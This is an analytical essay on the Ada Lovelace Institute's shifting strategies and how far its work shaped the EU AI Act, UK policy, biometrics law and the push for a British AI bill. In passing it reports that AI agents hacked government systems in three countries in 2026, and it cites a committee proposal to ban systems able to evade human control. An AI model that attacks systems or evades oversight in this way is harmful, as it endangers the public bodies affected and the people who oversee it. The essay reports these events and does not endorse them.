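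The sixth goal was to help build the field of "AI ethics". Its signs of success were about researchers and experts working across disciplines, not new laws. Another of the five programmes, "Ethics and accountability in practice", covered algorithm audits, impact assessments and inspection by regulators. In 2018 the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted to work out what ethical practice was. Now it also wanted to check whether people followed it, and was interested in asking technology workers how their employers applied ethical principles and whether the companies' internal ethics processes worked.

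### Incentives, public services and power, 2025–28

By 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute was less confident that governments would regulate. It named eight obstacles to its mission: the "arms race" between countries, concentrated market power, slow government responses, the loss of existing protections in exchange for uncertain economic gains, poor tools and incentives for evaluation, people's shrinking control over data and AI, a lack of transparency, and declining trust in information and institutions.

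Only two of the eight are mainly about the rules. A new law could help with several of the others, such as transparency, but it would not by itself produce evidence that a hospital's AI system works or give the hospital another supplier. The complaint about economic promises is still current. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that the public should demand more than promises of growth from companies that warn of existential risks in their own technology.

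The four objectives for 2025–28 are to explore what "AI in the public interest" could mean, to shape the use of AI where it affects people most (chiefly in the public sector), to inform incentives for managing risk, and to examine ways of redistributing power and opportunity. The word "regulation" does not appear in the descriptions of these objectives, and the closest they come is a warning about "deregulatory attitudes". The Institute still plans to improve policymakers' proposals in Britain, the EU and elsewhere, but it now treats law as one part of "AI governance".

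Objective 3 is based on a principle about the chain of organisations from a model's developer to its final user. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that whichever of them can best control a given risk should have both the power and a credible incentive to do so. For example, a hospital might buy a tool that sorts patients' messages by urgency from a supplier that built it on a large company's general-purpose model. The company can alter the model, the supplier can test the tool on realistic messages, and the hospital can have a nurse check the results. The hospital has a strong incentive to avoid missing an emergency, but it can't look inside the model or change it. The company has that power, but its contract may leave any liability with somebody else, so it may lack the incentive to use it.

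Regulation could fix both. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants to study procurement, assurance and investment. In this example, the hospital could refuse to buy the tool without seeing test results, an independent firm could check it, and the supplier's investors could insist on better controls to protect their money.

These alternatives probably depend on law more than they seem to. One hospital has little bargaining power against a very large company. An assurance firm can check only what the developer lets it see, and an investor has less reason to worry about liability if the courts are unlikely to impose it, as may often be the case in Britain. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes a "patchy and confused" legal landscape in which developers are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The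 committee of MPs and peers concluded that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for doing so. This is very close to the Institute's principle, though the committee may not have taken it from there.

The principle is easiest to apply when one company both develops and deploys the AI. After AI agents hacked government bodies in the summer of 2026, Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Institute, said that only the agents' developers and deployers could have changed the outcome. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that OpenAI was both developer and deployer. When three organisations are involved, as in the hospital example, somebody still has to decide how much each of them should have done.

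The Ada Lovelace Institute was already interested in public services and power, but it gave both more prominence in 2025. The algorithmic state had been one of five programmes. The public sector now has its own objective, with health and care, education, justice and welfare as priorities. The Institute will look for both uses of AI that improve services and "red lines", and will help to develop and pilot evaluation methods.

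The Institute's approach to power has changed more. In 2021 it planned to rebalance power by making AI systems accountable, mostly through audits, assessments and oversight. Those methods can restrain a company without reducing its dominance. Under Objective 4, the Institute wants proposals for "alternative political economies" that would spread power and opportunity more widely, and it plans to study what the public expects as public services come to rely on big technology companies. Redistributing power in this way is much further from practical ethics than auditing is, and much harder for a small research institute to achieve.

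### Was there a turn from ethics to regulation?

The Institute's vocabulary did change. Ethics was the main subject of the prospectus, but the word "ethical" appears only once in the 2025–28 strategy, in the aim the Institute has kept since 2018. Regulation was at first one item in a list and later became a programme focused on a particular European law. The essay by Kind, the Institute's director, also shows a wish to move the field away from abstract principles.

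Still, the early Institute was less philosophical than the idea of a turn from ethics to regulation suggests. It named law and power as concerns in 2018, and by its first strategy it was asking for new regulation, mainly of data. It turned to AI laws in 2021, so the shift from data to AI is at least as noticeable as the one from ethics to regulation.

The Institute also continued to ask ethical questions. In 2025 it asked different communities what AI in the public interest would be and where their red lines lay, which is much the same question as "Whose values?" in the prospectus. It has largely stopped calling this ethics, possibly because the word had become associated with companies' statements of principle.

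The Institute's own papers and staff partly explain why the strategies changed. In VentureBeat, Kind gave her view that the events of 2020 had strengthened the third wave: the Black Lives Matter movement, the pandemic, the protests over exam grades set by an algorithm, and a Court of Appeal ruling against police use of facial recognition. These may well have influenced the 2021 goals on inequality and power, but Kind was describing the field as a whole, and the strategy doesn't link its goals to these events. They also cannot explain why regulation was already in the 2018 prospectus. The appointment of a human rights lawyer is a plausible reason for the first strategy's greater emphasis on law, but that is also an inference.

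The 2025 case is better documented. In a foreword to that year's strategy, Gaia Marcus, by then the director, wrote of "deregulatory headwinds worldwide" and of governments and powerful technology companies that believed they were in a race. The Institute cites the deregulatory mood again when explaining Objective 3. It probably took up procurement and investment because new laws had become harder to win, though it does not say so.

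### Artificial general intelligence and existential risk

In its early years the Institute said little about very advanced AI. The prospectus noted that machines could not yet "think". The research roadmap by Whittlestone and colleagues focused on short- and medium-term issues, and noted that other groups, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were working on the longer-term challenges.

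In 2025, countries were betting on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, while experts disagreed about how to build it and whether it was possible. In that year's Ada Lovelace Institute strategy, Marcus describes three competing accounts of AI. Some people think a constant AI companion is worth the surveillance that comes with it. Others see AI as an existential threat that overshadows every present harm. A third group sees it as at best a clever but trivial novelty, and at worst a source of harm that falls mainly on vulnerable people. Marcus expects each account to prove incomplete on its own.

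That is almost certainly true, but it doesn't help much with the second account, which is partly a prediction. Someone who expects AI to kill everybody may have nothing useful to say about hospitals or schools and still be right about the most important thing. A policymaker needs to know how likely the prediction is, and calling the account "incomplete" doesn't tell them.

The "trivial novelty" account became very hard to defend in 2026, when AI agents from American companies attacked government systems in three countries. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The science writer Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, wrote that the AI industry had imposed the extinction story. Breese says British legislators are caught between preventing a future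 catastrophe and dealing with harms that are already happening.

None of the Institute's four objectives mentions existential risk, although Objective 3 includes a plan to help policymakers prepare for AI agents. The Institute's principle about incentives could extend to catastrophic risks, since the developers of the most advanced models are among those best able to manage them. But many commercial incentives rely on the fear of having to pay for damage later, and nobody could collect compensation after an extinction. Preventing one would have to depend more on rules that apply before a company builds or releases a system, which is a reason to emphasise regulation more than the 2025–28 objectives do.

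## What evidence is there that the approach works?

The Ada Lovelace Institute has evidence that lawmakers have read its work and that a major law resembles some of its recommendations. It has much less evidence that any law would be different without it.

### The promise to measure

In its first strategy, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that it did not want to be a "talking shop". It promised to publish an annual impact report and be open about its failures. It also planned to count downloads and citations and, where possible, measure whether an outcome had gone up or down.

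The first annual report did not appear on time. In December 2020 Kind wrote that the pandemic had disrupted the plan, and published a long blog post about the year instead. Kind admitted that work on AI and the environment had been given lower priority and that the Institute had a long way to go in making its staff more representative, and asked readers to hold it to account on both. But these were shortcomings in what the Institute did, and the post included little about whether its work had changed anything.

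No annual impact report seems to have followed, and no outside evaluation of the whole Institute seems to be public. *The Ada Lovelace Institute in 2022* (Kind, 2022) describes a year-long evaluation of the JUST AI racial justice fellowships, but that was only one programme. The Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report 2025* (2026) has a two-page chapter on the Institute, but this is the charity's account of its own programme, not an outside evaluation.

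The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2021–24 strategy came closest to providing a scorecard, by listing 20 signs of success. Some were almost certain to happen, such as new structures for governing data being "under discussion in policy arenas". Another, "solutions and interventions to improve the outcomes of data-driven technologies" for vulnerable communities, has no main verb, so it's unclear what would have to happen. The most useful sign was the one about accountability mechanisms in AI laws. By the end of 2024, the European Union had an AI law with such mechanisms, while Britain had no AI law.

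The Ada Lovelace Institute dropped the signs of success from its 2025–28 strategy. Under each objective it lists things it will do, such as convening experts, evaluating proposals and "spotlight[ing]" new thinking, and it could do most of them without anybody else changing their behaviour. This is awkward because the Institute criticised the government for much the same failing in its May 2026 report, *Measuring Up*. It warned that the government had no good way to tell whether its oversight of AI was working, according to Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*.

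### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Institute opened a Brussels office the same year. In March 2022 it published 18 recommendations. Its central request, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *‘Globally significant’ AI Act must recognise those affected by AI* (2022), was for the law to recognise "affected persons". One example is a job applicant rejected by a company's software, who neither made the software nor chose to use it.

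The EU institutions reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, after closed negotiations known as trilogues. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Law & Policy*, an account of its own impact, says that over half of its 18 recommendations were "implemented in some form", but gives only a few examples. The table compares some of the Institute's requests with the final Act. The last three requests come from its 2023 briefing for the trilogues, *An EU AI Act that works for people and society*, and the rest are from 2022.

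| The Institute's request | The final Act |
|---|---|
| Recognise affected persons | Covers affected persons in the EU, but does not define the term |
| Give them rights to complain and take collective action | Provides for both |
| Ban emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, with rare exceptions | Bans emotion recognition at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions, and bans categorisation that infers certain sensitive traits |
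| Judge risk by a system's "reasonably foreseeable" purpose | Classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose |
| Require regular impact evaluations of high-risk systems in use | Requires developers to monitor these systems, as the 2021 draft did, but not to evaluate their impact regularly |
| Add no new filters to the high-risk category | Exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk |
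| Require independent assessment of foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) before release | Requires developers to evaluate the most capable models, but does not require an independent assessment |
| Give a citizens' assembly or panel of users a permanent role in advising the new AI Office | Creates an advisory forum, without a citizens' assembly or panel |

The claim of "over half" may well be right, but it depends on how partial matches are counted. The ban on emotion recognition, for example, covers employers and schools but not the police. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) itself called the Act a "workable, pragmatic compromise" in a statement urging governments to approve it.

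The timing of the Institute's work on affected persons is some evidence that it influenced the Act. The Commission's draft gave people no right to complain. The Institute had been calling for recognition of affected persons since 2021, and the final Act included a right to complain. By the end of 2022, Kind could also point to new provisions in the European Parliament's text for updating the list of high-risk uses and consulting affected groups.

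But more than 100 civil society organisations had also jointly asked, in November 2021, for redress for affected people and limits on emotion recognition. And by 2023, the Institute's briefing was often backing what the Parliament had already proposed, including in all five of its headline recommendations on the AI Office, the new central body for enforcing the Act. If the Parliament won those points in negotiations, the law would match the recommendations even if no negotiator had read the briefing.

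Counting the recommendations that match the law proves little about the Institute's influence. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 18 recommendations were popular enough to have an 80% chance of becoming law without the Institute, and that the other 8 had a 25% chance. On average, 8 of the popular ones and 2 of the others, over half of the total, would have become law anyway.

The Institute probably had some influence, though the count can't show how much. It was early and specific, had commissioned a serious legal opinion, and had staff in Brussels to explain it.

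The score in December 2023 also did not settle what people would get from the AI Act. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its first prohibitions applied from February 2025 (Whittaker, *AI law, regulation and policy highlights from 2024*). The rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, according to King & Spalding's *EU & UK AI Round-up* (2025). That November the Commission published its draft Digital Omnibus, which would postpone most duties for high-risk systems, including the assessments of effects on fundamental rights that the Institute had supported. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Artificial Intelligence Annual Review 2025* expected the draft to bring further uncertainty in 2026.

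The Institute also failed to secure new liability rules. After the deal on the Act, its European policy lead said in the European AI Fund's *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute* that it was essential to restart work on the AI Liability Directive, which was meant to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive.

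### Cited in Westminster

The British government's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation cited an Institute blog post on general-purpose AI three times. The paper proposed that existing regulators should each deal with AI in their own sector, without a new AI law. The Institute's main criticism was the lack of legislation.

In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* set out what the Institute wanted instead. It made 18 recommendations, separate from the 18 in the European set, and grouped them under coverage, capability and urgency. Coverage was a problem because large parts of the economy had no regulator that could regulate AI. Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute* lists recruitment and employment among them, along with the parts of central government that no regulator oversees directly.

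The government kept its approach, but in its February 2024 response to the consultation it reproduced the Institute's analysis of why general-purpose AI is hard to regulate sector by sector, and accepted that AI would eventually require legislation. This is a better sign of influence than the three citations, because the Institute's argument bears directly on what the government conceded. However, many others were making the same argument, and accepting that legislation would eventually be needed did not commit ministers to introducing any.

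Citations are weak evidence that the approach works, because an official can cite a critic's work without accepting any of the criticism. For example, an official drafting a policy paper might cite it only for a clear explanation of how one company's model ends up inside another company's product. The citation may even make the policy paper look better informed.

Parliamentary committees also cited the Institute, and agreed with it more. The Commons Science and Technology Committee referred to its evidence several times and called for "greater urgency" over legislation. But committees can't pass laws, and they may quote the witnesses who best express what their members already think.

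The Institute worked more directly on the text of a law with the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, through which the government meant to loosen data protection rules. It says it gave evidence to the committee of MPs examining the bill, briefed members of both Houses, and drafted amendments on biometrics. Labour, then in opposition, tabled several of these amendments, which MPs debated but did not pass. The Institute says it expected this, and that the debate built momentum for the House of Lords and the next Parliament.

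The next Parliament was a good test of that momentum, because an opposition party risks little by tabling an amendment when it will not have to deal with the result. The bill lapsed when the 2024 election was called, and Labour, which had tabled the amendments, won and could now write its own law. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left out the earlier plan to abolish the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, but it did not create the general regime for biometrics that the Institute wanted.

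### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

The Citizens' Biometrics Council was the Institute's most ambitious early attempt to involve the public in a debate about law. It began with two groups, in Bristol and Manchester. The Institute planned for 60 members but later gave the number as 50. Members heard from experts and discussed facial recognition and similar technologies over about a year, moving online partway through because of the pandemic. Kind puts the total at more than 300 hours of discussion.

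In its recommendations, published in March 2021, the Council called for more comprehensive legislation on biometrics, an independent oversight body with real authority, and minimum standards for designing and using the technology. These recommendations were more useful to a government than a petition for a ban would have been, because they did not simply reject facial recognition.

There is some evidence that a regulator took notice. In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office worked with members of the Council on a new project. The Institute's 2022 proposals for a biometrics law also followed similar lines.

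The law moved very slowly. When the Council reported, British police had no dedicated statute for live facial recognition and relied on common-law powers and general rules such as data protection law. The Home Office opened a consultation on a specific legal framework in December 2025, nearly five years later. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still noting in September 2026 that public bodies used AI to identify people in real time in public places, and that Britain lacked the bans on misusing biometric data that the committee wanted.

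The Institute had convened the Council itself, and no ministry appears to have promised to act on the results. The outcome therefore fits the Institute's later view that deliberation needs political backing to succeed, and is poor evidence for the more hopeful idea that a well-informed public panel can create that backing.

### Britain's missing AI bill

In July 2024 the new Labour government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament, that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful AI models. As of early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

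The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry into AI in July 2025 and published its report on 14 September 2026. The committee wants a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. As Rijo describes the proposals, developers would need approval before releasing high-risk systems, organisations would have to tell people when they use AI in ways that significantly affect them, and some uses would be illegal, including inferring people's emotions. The committee would also ban very powerful systems that could cause widespread serious harm, for instance by evading human control.

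Most of this is close to what the Institute has been asking for. The Institute's Michael Birtwistle gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025. (*Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) lists his employer as the "Ada Lovelace Foundation".) He told members that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well", as Computer Weekly reported, and that employment and recruitment still had no regulator, a gap the Institute had described in 2023.

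The committee heard the Institute's evidence and reached a similar conclusion, but it also received more than 70 written submissions, held ten evidence sessions and had a law professor, Karen Yeung, as its special adviser. The report's summary does not attribute the case for a bill to any witness. The Institute may have helped to persuade the committee, or it may have been one of many contributors making the same argument.

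The Joint Committee on Human Rights' view of the EU law also reflects less well on the Institute than its view of Britain. Its members thought the AI Act could be a useful starting point for developers' duties. But the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that nowhere in the world had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose".

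The government should have replied by 14 November. It had not done so by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). In the letter, ten signatories from campaign groups and a university centre urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to bring in a bill. The Institute was not among them. Privacy International, which signed the letter, says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with "no commitments".

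Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in September that there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence because it lacked the infrastructure and copyright law impeded the training of models. John Buyers, a technology lawyer, told Breese that this overstated the law. Developers who train on unlicensed material risk a lawsuit from its owners, which is different from a ban. Buyers also said that no British law was written specifically for frontier models. Burnham has promised a global code on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, but a code need not involve a British law.

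The Institute has made the case for legislation under three prime ministers from two parties. Incentives seem to explain the British record much better than a lack of evidence under all three, which is consistent with the Institute's 2025–28 strategy.

### Is "contribution" a good enough answer?

The Ada Lovelace Institute responds to doubts about its influence by saying that it claims only to have contributed to outcomes. In 2021 it promised to attribute impact to its activities "realistically in a complex ecosystem". This is fair, because dozens of groups lobbied on the AI Act, and none of them would get any credit if it went only to a sole cause.

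But being present when something happened is not a contribution unless it made some difference. The Institute also sometimes claims more than having taken part. In its 2025–28 strategy, it writes that it has "shaped and influenced" the AI Act and the governance of biometrics.

An evaluator could investigate this by finding out, for each recommendation, who first proposed the wording, when it entered the draft, who else pushed for it, and what the negotiators remember. Recommendations that few others made would be the most informative, because a match would be harder to explain without the Institute's influence. The citizens' assembly for the AI Office may be one of these, but it did not get into the Act. The data protection amendments also failed, although they have the clearest paper trail from the Institute to Parliament of the four cases.

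Leaving an organisation to evaluate its own impact carries a known risk. In *Failures in impact evaluation*, Jancovich, Pitches and Stevenson (2025), writing about research in general, argue that assuming it will bring positive change may encourage "narratives of success that mask stories of failure". The Institute does better than that in places, since it reports that MPs did not pass its amendments. On the AI Act, however, it reports only the share of its recommendations that succeeded. Up to eight of the 18 failed, and the Institute could learn a lot by publishing which ones and asking the negotiators why.
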